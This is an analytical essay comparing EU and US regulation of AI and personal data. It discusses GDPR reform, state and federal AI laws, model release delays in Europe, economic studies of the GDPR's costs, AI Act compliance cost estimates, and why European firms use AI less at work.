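The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but none is law yet. The most far-reaching would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information that could identify someone would not always be covered. For the startup, CVs with the names removed might then sometimes have fallen outside the law.

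The member states rejected that change when they agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the position as simplification. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition but clarify the legal ground for training AI on personal data, and allow some use of sensitive data in training, with safeguards. Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, and Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political groups were still far apart in early October.

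Privacy groups call the plan a blanket permission for AI training, according to Ströbele Romero. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used their right to see their data to defend themselves against the company. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, by contrast, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv accuses the member states of retreating from simplification. So the startup has to plan for the existing GDPR, and it is hard to predict when or how much the law will change.

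### What the same startup meets in the United States

The US has no general federal law on AI or privacy, but the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to hiring, whatever tool the employer uses, so Tangen's remark that America has "no regulation" is wrong for this company. If software rejects Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones, an employer can be liable even if nobody intended it, unless the criteria are relevant to the job and necessary for the business.

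US federal agencies each enforce the laws of their own field. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical AI before companies can sell it, the Federal Trade Commission pursues false advertising, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles discrimination in hiring. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle the commission's claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases that rest only on unequal outcomes, so companies now have less to fear from federal officials in such cases.

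Private plaintiffs can still sue. Derek Mobley, who says that employers using Workday's screening software turned him down more than 100 times, sued Workday itself. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed it to go forward as a nationwide age discrimination case, open to other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies the claims. According to one of its court filings, its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, so even a payment of $1 for each would total $1.1 billion. A startup would have screened far fewer applicants, but it would also have much less money to defend itself in court.

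Some states and cities have added their own rules. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and Illinois requires employers to notify people when they use AI in employment decisions. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that resembled the European approach, but replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law applies from January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that it covers only automated tools used for "consequential decisions" and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must still make disclosures and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

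Discrimination remains illegal in Colorado. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that software companies and their customers can each be liable according to their share of the fault. Colorado's law also voids contract clauses that shield a company from liability for its own discrimination, so a large employer cannot make the startup that supplies its software pay for everything.

| For the screening startup | EU | Colorado, from January 2027 | A state without an AI law |
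|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a legal ground to train on old CVs | Yes | Generally no | Generally no |
| Has to manage and document risks before selling | From December 2027 | Only limited documentation | No |
| Applicants must learn about the software | Yes | Yes, in covered decisions | Usually no |
| Who pays for illegal discrimination | Mainly the employer | Employer and supplier, by share of fault | Employer; the supplier's liability is unsettled |

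### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants to remove many of these state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its attempts. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force at the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A White House plan in March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

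None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state law. No court had ruled on the question by late November. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's original law, but the state rewrote it before any ruling. The lawsuits may have influenced the rewrite, in which case federal pressure helped change a state law without a court victory.

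Congress might settle the matter. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but would keep general laws and rules for businesses that use AI, so most hiring rules would probably survive. On 19 November Trahan, whose party will control the House from January, called for a version that sets only minimum requirements and lets states go further.

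The startup therefore faces one AI law in 27 EU countries and a changing mix of laws in 50 American states. This partly reverses the usual complaint that Europe's rules are more fragmented than America's. But most American states require little of the startup in advance, so it could begin in one of them and comply with Colorado's or New York's laws after it has revenue. In the EU, the same duties for high-risk systems apply from the first sale in any country.

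### Does Europe prevent harm while America compensates for it?

People often summarise the difference by saying that Europe regulates in advance and America lets people sue afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out when each approach works better. Lawsuits have an advantage when companies understand the risks of their products better than officials do, because the threat of damages leads them to use that knowledge. But the threat fails if the company is too poor to pay, or if victims can't show who harmed them. Advance rules avoid both problems, but they also impose costs on companies that would never have harmed anyone.

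Hiring software partly supports both sides of this argument. It favours European-style rules because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, let alone why, and a 20-person startup could not compensate thousands of them. But there is still no agreed way to measure fairness in every hiring tool, and the missing standards suggest that officials did not know what to require.

Europe relies more on regulation in advance and the US more on lawsuits afterwards, but both do some of each. In the US, medical AI needs approval in advance, and New York City requires audits. Europeans can sue under the GDPR and discrimination law.

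The history of regulation also suggests that Europeans are not cautious by nature. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel compared health, safety and environmental rules over five decades. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US was often stricter, for example on car exhaust and on aerosol sprays that damage the ozone layer. After about 1990, Europe more often adopted the stricter new rules, including those on genetically modified food, hormones in beef, and chemicals. Vogel attributes the change mainly to politics. He argues that scandals such as mad cow disease made European voters demand protection, while Republicans in Congress turned against new regulation.

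Vogel chose prominent cases, which may exaggerate the reversal. Jonathan Wiener and colleagues tried to avoid this in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011) by supplementing their case studies with a random sample of 100 risks from a list of nearly 3,000. Researchers scored whether Europe or the US regulated each risk more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference over the whole period and only a modest shift towards European strictness after 1990. For many risks, the relative strictness of the two never changed. The case studies also include examples of greater American caution, such as tighter limits on blood donors who might carry the human form of mad cow disease.

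The two books disagree less than they seem to. One uses a random sample of risks, which gives obscure risks the same weight as famous ones, while Vogel studied the risks that voters and politicians fought over. AI is now clearly one of those, so the pattern he found may be the better guide to it. But neither book covers AI, and the sample ends in 2004. Together they give good reason to reject the idea that Europeans are always more cautious, since Europe and the United States have switched places as the more cautious side on important risks within a few decades.

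### Are Americans less worried about AI?

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across the countries. Italy, also at 50%, was the only European country surveyed that matched the US.

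Americans also want rules. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Almost anyone would agree with that, so a question about the trade-off between rules and speed is more useful. On that question, 80% preferred to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred faster development. In another Pew survey that year, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far.

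European polls show similar views. In the EU's Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84% said that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and transparency, though more than 60% viewed robots and AI at work positively. The questions in the European and American polls differ too much to show which public wants more regulation, but nothing in the answers suggests that American law is lighter because Americans want it to be. Vogel's explanation, that party politics blocks new federal rules many voters want, fits the answers better.

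Trust in regulators differs more. Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, while across the 25 countries a median of 55% trusted their own. Across those same countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively and 37% trusted the US. Trust also varies widely within Europe, and only 22% of Greeks trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively.

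Worry does not seem to stop people from using AI. Italians and Americans were equally concerned in Pew's survey, yet Americans are far more likely to use generative AI in their jobs. Two countries are weak evidence, but people can fear what AI will do to jobs or elections and still use it to write a report, and their employers may expect them to. Some of the worry could also come from using AI and seeing both what it can do and how it fails.

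The Commission argues in its draft guidelines that strict rules for sensitive uses promote trust and AI uptake. The American figures fit poorly with a strong version of this claim, because Americans trust their regulators less than Europeans do and use AI more. However, opinion surveys cannot rule out that Europeans would use AI even less without the rules.

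## Have European rules delayed AI products or made them costlier?

American companies release most of their AI models in Europe without delay. The most systematic count of the exceptions is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

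Those percentages come to about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK. The study's total of 68 therefore seems to count a model twice if the company held it back in both places.

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each case. They attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. Data protection law was the main legal obstacle, especially where companies wanted to train on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more problems than models that handle only text.

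The researchers rightly call these attributions tentative. Companies rarely publish their legal advice, so outsiders rely heavily on what companies choose to announce. Blaming a regulator is less embarrassing than admitting that a product is unfinished, so some of the 56 cases may belong with the nine.

The UK never had to wait for a top-ranked model, and the EU had to wait only once, when Anthropic took 71 days to bring the web version of Claude 3 Opus to EU users. European developers could still build on the model from the day of its American release.

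Meta held back a far larger share of its releases than the other three companies, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK, so the combined rate for those three must be below 11%. Delays have become rarer over time. GovAI suggests this is because the companies grew from research groups into businesses with legal departments and a stronger reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

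In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. They limited a few models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, to selected organisations. US export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, a model that had been widely available. GovAI concludes that American national security policy may now be a bigger barrier to European access than European regulation.

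### What the count says about particular laws

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, but its study barely tested the Act's effects. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The researchers warned that enforcement could still create barriers, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026).

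After leaving the EU, the UK kept a data protection law nearly the same as the GDPR, yet companies held back fewer models there. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. If so, the EU could remove some delays without changing the GDPR by giving companies earlier and clearer answers. The UK is also outside the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, which could explain some of the difference, though GovAI did not find strong evidence that laws other than the GDPR caused delays.

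### Legal caution or pressure on lawmakers?

GovAI's count of language models leaves out many AI features in phones, search engines and social networks. Jackson (2025), in *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, reports that the AI chatbot in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram came to the EU 18 months after the US. Google's AI summaries of search results arrived nine months late and were available in only eight member states at the time of the report. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable in both the EU and the UK in January 2025, weeks after its launch elsewhere. The AI Act doesn't apply in the UK, so it cannot have kept Sora out of that market.

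Many European policymakers believe that companies delay products to make a political point, according to Oona Lagercrantz of the think tank CEPA. The companies say they are being prudent.

In at least two cases, companies put off AI plans after a regulator objected. Google postponed its chatbot Bard in 2023 after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns. In 2024 the same authority objected to Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta paused it, although it had already sent more than two billion notifications telling users how to opt out. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features because the Digital Markets Act might require it to open them to competing devices and services, which it said would endanger users' privacy and security. This case is less clear because Apple was acting on its own reading of the law, which also suited its preference for keeping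 its products closed.

The suspicion that companies withhold models as a lobbying tactic fits Meta best. It withheld more models than its competitors did, and in September 2024 it drafted an open letter, signed by more than 50 companies, warning that others could build on technology Europe could not get. Meta also loses relatively little revenue by withholding a model, because it gives its Llama models away. But it also had an unusually serious legal problem, because it wanted to train on the posts of millions of Europeans.

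The timing is evidence against lobbying as the general explanation for the delays. In early 2026 the EU was debating changes to both the AI Act and the GDPR, so a company that used delays as a threat had good reason to do so then. GovAI found no such delay among public models in those months. A company that charges for its products also loses revenue by staying out of a market of 448 million people, which makes delay an expensive way to lobby. Caution therefore seems a better explanation for most of the delays, though a cautious company may still welcome the publicity.

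Defenders of the rules say a late product is not necessarily a loss. Jackson quotes Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who argues that consumers miss nothing if a product cannot meet the law, because it is not yet safe to sell. Enforcement has sometimes won concessions, as when X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its model Grok after the Irish authority took it to court. Věra Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, accepted that products might come "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else" but thought the wait worthwhile. The 18-month delay to Meta's chatbot was three times the longest she mentioned.

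### What the GDPR did to data storage and computing

Economists have had much longer to study the GDPR than the AI Act. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) is the largest study of the GDPR's effect on ordinary companies. It uses a large cloud provider's records of how much data each customer stored every month and how much computing it bought.

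They compared companies that used data centres only in Europe, including the UK, with companies in the same industry that used them only in the US. They also matched companies by how heavily they had used the cloud before the GDPR. The main comparison runs from July 2015 to March 2020 to avoid distortion from the pandemic. Before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the two groups followed similar trends.

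In the first year after that, European companies stored about 13% less data than comparable American ones, and in the second year about 26% less. Their use of computing fell by 8% and then 15%. (These estimates are in logarithms. Converted to exact percentages, the second-year figures are about 23% and 14%.) Because these falls are relative to American companies, the amount of data European companies stored may still have grown every year, but more slowly.

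The fall in computing suggests that companies gave up some useful work with data, because deleting unused files alone would not have reduced their need for computing.

To turn this into a cost, the economists first estimated how companies adjust their mix of storage and computing when cloud prices change. They then calculated that the price of data would have had to rise by 22% on average, and by 28% for software companies, to produce the shift that followed the GDPR. Smaller companies faced larger increases.

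The effect on total costs is much smaller. Storage makes up only 23% of what companies spend on storing and processing data, so the combined cost rose by 3.9%. Companies also spend far more on wages, buildings and equipment than on the cloud, so production costs rose by about 0.6% for software companies, 0.2% for other services and 0.1% for manufacturers. For EU companies in these industries, that still adds up to €18.1 billion a year.

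Demirer and colleagues got similar results for customers that used only this provider, and for startups, which seldom own servers. This suggests that the results don't come from European customers moving their data to another cloud provider or back to their own computers. Cloud prices also did not diverge between Europe and the US.

The study's omissions are more serious. It excludes multinationals and covers only costs that grow with the amount of data. A data protection officer costs much the same however little data a company has, so the 0.6% probably understates the burden on a very small business. The study also leaves out any innovation that the law prevented. Its data predate ChatGPT, and Meta's models were held up by doubt about whether the company could train on the data at all, not by the higher cost of storing data.

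### Apps that disappeared and apps that never came

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter until late 2017, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Over the surrounding year, 1.4 million apps left the store, about 1.1 million more than usual.

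Consumers probably missed few of the departing apps, because they had only about 3% of total use. The researchers worry more about apps that developers never launched. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%, and the number that reached 100,000 installations within a given time fell by 40%.

After the law, the market share of each new batch of apps fell by 45%, almost as much as the number of apps in it. So the missing apps would have been about as popular as the ones that appeared. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, the law would have stopped mainly apps that few people would have used, and the market share of new apps would have fallen little. Janßen and colleagues use a model of how readily people replace one app with another to estimate that, in the long run, consumers lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

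That figure rests on the assumption that the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps, and the study has no comparison group unaffected by the law. The researchers looked for one outside the EU. In the year after the GDPR, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps from developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. The researchers think the law affected developers everywhere, since it covers anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, but something else could have affected apps worldwide.

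Google's removal of more than 700,000 rule-breaking apps in 2017 is an unlikely explanation, because it came before the spike, and the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google doesn't control. Apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a phone's location, were almost twice as likely as other apps to leave within a quarter of the law taking effect. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. So the GDPR very likely caused much of the 47% fall, though perhaps not all of it.

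Either way, the result is poor evidence for a gap between Europe and the US. If the law drove out Indian and Japanese apps as often as European ones, it shrank the app market without putting European developers at a particular disadvantage.

### Venture deals after the GDPR

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), the study that politicians and lobbyists quote most, found that the number of monthly venture deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the US after the GDPR took effect. Comparing the EU with other countries, such as Canada, Israel and Japan, gave a similar result, which makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to an American boom.

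Differences between companies also suggest that the law contributed to the fall in investment. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the publisher's account of the original paper, reports a fall of about 31% for startups that rely more on data and 34% for early-stage deals. The fall was also larger for companies that sell to consumers than for those that sell to businesses.

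But the original data end in April 2019, less than a year after the law took effect. The fall was largest in the first six months, and only part of it lasted. Investors may have held back until they knew how strictly authorities would enforce the law.

ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), from a Washington think tank that often opposes European digital rules, presents the 26% figure as a fall in venture investment since the GDPR. The study behind that figure measured a fall in the number of deals, relative to the US, over a short period, so it does not show how much less money European startups received in 2020 or 2025.

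The number may also overstate the European fall. An American investor who turned down a Berlin startup because of the GDPR may have invested the money in Boston instead, which would raise the American total used for comparison.

A newer study by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, uses a stricter test on data from 2014 to 2019. It compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the US. If investors had lost interest in Europe generally, investment should have fallen in both groups of European industries, but if the GDPR was the cause, it should have fallen more in the data-heavy ones. Funding rounds that involved American investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy European industries, relative to the others.

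This is good evidence that the GDPR discouraged some American investors, though some of the deals they passed up may still have gone ahead with other investors. An earlier version of the paper, by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), found that American investors who stayed relied more on joint deals with European lead investors, which made up for part of the decline. That version put the lost American investment at more than $1.58 billion a year across 24 EU countries, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment*. Startups may also lose the advice and customer contacts that an experienced American investor brings.

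### How long the effects lasted, and what the law gained

The effect on data storage grew through the second year. It began to level off in late 2020 and early 2021, according to extended data from Demirer and colleagues, but by then the pandemic and a new Californian privacy law had made the comparison less reliable. New apps stayed scarce, at about 60,000 a quarter in 2020, less than a third of the number before the GDPR. The effect on venture deals weakened after six months, and the published studies cover deals only up to 2019.

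None of this research puts a monetary value on privacy, which the GDPR was meant to protect. Janßen and colleagues found that about 50% of apps launched before the GDPR asked for at least one sensitive permission, compared with 44% of those launched afterwards, although part of that fall continued an earlier trend. Their estimate of the loss to consumers does not count the benefit of greater privacy.

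Lawmakers probably intended to prevent some of the lost business. If a startup that planned to sell its users' location data failed to get funding, it would count as a lost venture deal, but only people who think it should have gone ahead would see that as a harm. The studies cannot separate these startups from others that would have used data harmlessly but could not afford the paperwork.

### Where the €29,000 estimate for the AI Act comes from

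The most widely quoted cost of complying with the AI Act is about €29,000 a year for each high-risk system. SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics 2026* gives this figure as €29,277 per AI system, but also lists about €52,000 for a single high-risk system without explaining the difference.

The smaller number goes back to the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out before the Commission published its proposal. The study put compliance costs at 17% of the investment in an AI system. The proposal assumed that an average high-risk system costs about €170,000, and €29,277 is just over 17% of that. The number is therefore a forecast made before the law existed, not a cost measured at a company. Because it is a share of investment, calling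 it an annual cost may also be wrong for a system that a company builds once.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17% applies only to a company that meets none of the requirements already. Most serious developers test their software's accuracy even without a law, so their extra cost is lower. In its proposal, the Commission estimated only €6,000 to €7,000 for the same average system.

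CEPS wrote this explanation in response to *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that belongs to ITIF. Mueller claimed that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS thinks he multiplied the 17% by all expected AI investment, although the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be 10% of the total. On that assumption, the estimate falls from €31 billion to about €3 billion, and the average cost of AI in Europe rises by 1.7%.

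Mueller had a better argument about quality management, the system of written procedures that a provider of high-risk AI must have. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because most companies that make AI already have such a system. CEPS estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Leaving this out may be reasonable for a maker of medical devices, but it is much less so for the 20-person company that sells software for screening job applicants. If that company has a turnover of €2 million, the set-up alone would cost 10% to 17% of a year's revenue, or six to eleven times the widely quoted €29,000. The simplified system that the 2026 amendment allows should reduce this cost, but it is uncertain by how much.

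Everyone in this argument had a stake in it. CEPS was defending its own work for the Commission. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, describe the Center for Data Innovation as a high-profile US lobbyist.

Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Act*, show how much the answer depends on the method. They imagined an AI company with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and revenue of €23.2 million, and calculated its costs in several ways:

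| Method | Cost | Share of revenue | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the 2021 study's percentages to the company's whole AI revenue | €3,977,779 | 17.3% | 70.6 |
| Apply them to research and development spending only | €610,947 | 2.7% | 10.8 |
| Add up the software and work that compliance requires | €301,200 | 1.3% | 2.75 |
| The same, with help from EU-supported innovation centres | €229,444 | 1.0% | 2.02 |

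The first row is hard to believe, because the company would need more people for compliance than it has developers. The third row looks the most realistic, but it is still about ten times €29,000. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a similar figure from the German AI Association, which in 2025 put annual operating costs at €300,000. The association represents the companies that would pay, but the two estimates still suggest that €29,000 is too low for a small company starting from nothing, and the €31 billion is too high for Europe.

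### What anyone can know about the AI Act so far

Economists studied the GDPR by comparing companies before and after it took effect. They can't yet do this for the AI Act's most expensive duties, because the EU has postponed the duties on software such as CV-screening tools until December 2027. Recent work on the Act mostly describes the problem. In a study for the European Parliament, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) conclude that the EU's digital laws are each well targeted but together create significant complexity. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis* (2025), by the industry association BDVA, discusses both the Act's costs and ways it might stimulate the market. Neither study uses a before-and-after comparison to measure how much investment AI startups have lost or gained.

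The history of the GDPR suggests that investors react mostly after a law's duties apply, though they could have reacted to the AI Act earlier. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, two years before it took effect, and *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the original venture study, found considerably smaller effects in those two years than after May 2018. Demirer and colleagues found little sign that companies cut their data early. The AI Act may differ, because investors who lived through the GDPR know what to expect. If they react as they did to the GDPR, the effect on high-risk AI will show up mainly in 2028, and its absence today is weak evidence that the Act is harmless.

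### How much of the gap could these effects explain?

Relative to GDP, American AI companies raised about eight times as much venture capital in 2025 as those in the EU. If the whole 26% fall in deals had lasted until 2025 and reduced funding for AI companies by the same percentage, reversing it would still leave the American figure at about six times the EU's. Even if regulation had halved the EU's AI investment, which is more than these studies support, removing it would leave a ratio of about four. Regulation could explain the entire gap only if it had cut the EU's AI investment by 88%.

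The gap in venture capital also predates the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. In the graph that accompanies NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), American investors were making roughly 200 deals a month at home in 2014 and about 80 in the EU, a difference that partly reflects investors' preference for nearby companies.

The UK is further evidence against blaming the GDPR for most of the gap. It has almost the same data protection law as the EU, yet its AI companies raised about as much in 2025 as those in all 27 member states combined. The UK has advantages unrelated to data law, including London's financial industry, and its regulators have been less aggressive. But a rule that both share cannot be the main reason the UK does so much better than the EU.

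Delayed models can explain little of the gap in AI use at work, which was still wide in early 2026, when no public model was arriving late. Earlier delays may have slowed the spread of AI use, especially when companies held back features in products people already used, because someone who would never open a chatbot may still read an AI summary at the top of a search page. A rise of less than 1% in production costs is also too small to explain much of the gap, although the fixed costs could matter for small firms.

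The studies contain the least evidence about frontier models. GovAI studied where four American developers released their models, but not whether European developers had trouble building such models. The GDPR applies to both when they handle Europeans' data, but an American company can launch at home first, while a Munich startup whose first customers are German cannot avoid the law that way. This could put European developers at a real disadvantage, which counting American models released late in Europe would not measure.

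## Does regulation explain why European firms use AI less?

Europeans use generative AI less at work than Americans partly because more of them have jobs in which few people in any country use it. A country with many small hotels will use less AI than one with many software companies, whatever its laws. So it helps to know how much of the gap comes from the mix of jobs before blaming regulation.

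### How much of the gap comes from the mix of jobs?

Bick and colleagues used an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to estimate what share of Europeans would use AI if they were as likely to use it as Americans in the same kind of job.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of Americans have office jobs, and that 55% of office workers use AI, compared with 25% of everyone else. The American rate is then 43%. Suppose also that only 40% of Europeans have office jobs, and that 47% of office workers and 22% of everyone else use AI. The European rate is then 32%. If both groups of Europeans used AI at the American rates, the European rate would rise to 37%. So six points of the 11-point gap arise because a smaller share of Europeans have office jobs, and the other five because Europeans use AI less than Americans in the same kind of job.

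The general formula is:

A_c − A_US = (X_c − X_US) β_US + X_c (β_c − β_US)

A is the share of workers who use AI, in European country c or in the US. X describes the make-up of the workforce, and β measures how much each characteristic changes a worker's chance of using AI. The part before the plus sign is the composition effect, which is six points in the example, and the part after it is everything else. Both are negative there, but one of them can be positive even for a country that is behind overall. (The April 2026 version of the paper has X_US after the plus sign, but the two parts add up to the full gap only with X_c.)

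The economists applied this to education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size together. Across the six European countries, the results were on average:

| Part of the gap | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Industry, occupation and firm size | About 4.1 |
| Age, education and sex | About 2.0 |
| Unexplained | 4.8 |
| Whole gap | 10.9 |

The mix of workers and firms therefore accounts for 6.1 points, or about 55% of the gap. In the Brookings interview *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?*, Adam Blandin, one of the five economists, put the share between a third and a half, so the 55% is best treated as approximate.

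The results for Sweden and the UK are the opposite of what one would expect if regulation were the main cause of the gap. With an American mix of workers and firms, Sweden would have nearly the same rate of AI use as the US, even though it has the GDPR, the AI Act and fairly strict employment protection. The UK would be even further behind the US with an American mix, although it has no AI Act and makes dismissal easier than Sweden does.

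Regulation could still contribute to the composition effect, because laws can shape the mix of firms. If privacy rules or labour law have kept European software companies few and small, part of the 6.1 points is an indirect effect of those laws.

### Employers who encourage AI

Bick and colleagues also asked workers whether their employer encouraged them to use AI, gave them AI tools or trained them to use it. Encouragement was by far the best predictor of whether workers used AI. Among workers who got neither tools nor training, 47% of those whose employers encouraged AI used it, compared with 10% of the others. Among those who got tools but no encouragement or training, 21% used it. Training made no difference once the economists allowed for encouragement and tools.

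American employers do much more to encourage their staff to use AI and give them the tools for it. In early 2026, 42% of American employees had both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. About 70% of French and Italian employees had no encouragement, tools or training, compared with 44% of Americans.

When the economists added encouragement to the decomposition, it alone accounted for 80% of the average gap, or about 8.7 points. Encouragement and the mix of jobs together accounted for more than 95% of the gap in every country except the UK, where the figure was 67%. The 80% and the earlier 55% total more than 100% because they overlap. Employers probably encourage AI more in some industries than in others, so part of the gap first attributed to industry is attributed to encouragement in the larger calculation.

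Employers' encouragement is hard to separate from AI use itself. Some employers encourage AI because their staff already use it or because it suits the work, and people who use AI may also remember being encouraged better than their colleagues do. The link between encouragement and use therefore doesn't show that European employers could close the gap simply by encouraging their staff. Even if encouragement has the full effect estimated, that would leave unexplained why European employers offer less of it.

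### Management, and American firms in Europe

Part of the reason may be how European firms manage their staff. In the World Management Survey, researchers interview managers and score how each firm sets targets, rewards performance and deals with poor performance. Across nine countries including the US, a country's average score has a correlation of 0.83 with the share of its firms that use AI in production. A correlation across nine countries could have many explanations, and the scores come from manufacturers in 2013 and 2014.

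Comparisons within countries give better evidence. A British government survey in 2023 found that 2% of the worst-managed tenth of firms used AI, compared with 20% of the best-managed tenth. The link remained after statisticians allowed for firms' size, age, industry and region. All these firms had the same national laws, so British regulation cannot explain a tenfold difference between them.

Bick and colleagues found the same pattern among workers. They asked whether people's employers rewarded performance, promoted on merit and acted when someone consistently did poor work. Workers whose employers scored one standard deviation higher were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026) reports that this held within all seven countries. But the score no longer predicted AI use once the economists allowed for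 employers' encouragement, tools and training. So well-managed firms seem to promote AI actively rather than offer bonuses and wait for staff to discover it.

In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that US-owned businesses in Europe got more productivity out of information technology than those owned by non-US multinationals. British workplaces also got more out of their computers after an American multinational took them over, but not after takeovers by other multinationals. Using management scores from several European countries, the economists traced most of the American advantage to stricter management of people, which meant promoting and rewarding good performers and dealing with bad ones.

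This is good evidence against the idea that European law by itself prevents firms from using technology well, because the American-owned workplaces were subject to the same law as their neighbours. It is not decisive, however, because multinationals have lawyers and can choose which businesses to buy. The takeovers were also in Britain, where American personnel practices are easier to introduce than in Italy, and the data predate the GDPR.

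Regulation may also affect how well firms are managed. In Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?*, the economist Luis Garicano gives three reasons why European firms score lower on management. Weaker competition lets badly managed firms survive, family members run more firms, and strict employment protection makes it hard to reward good workers and deal with bad ones. Bick and colleagues' three questions measured almost exactly the last of these. If Garicano is right, labour law could reduce AI use even in firms that never consider AI regulation.

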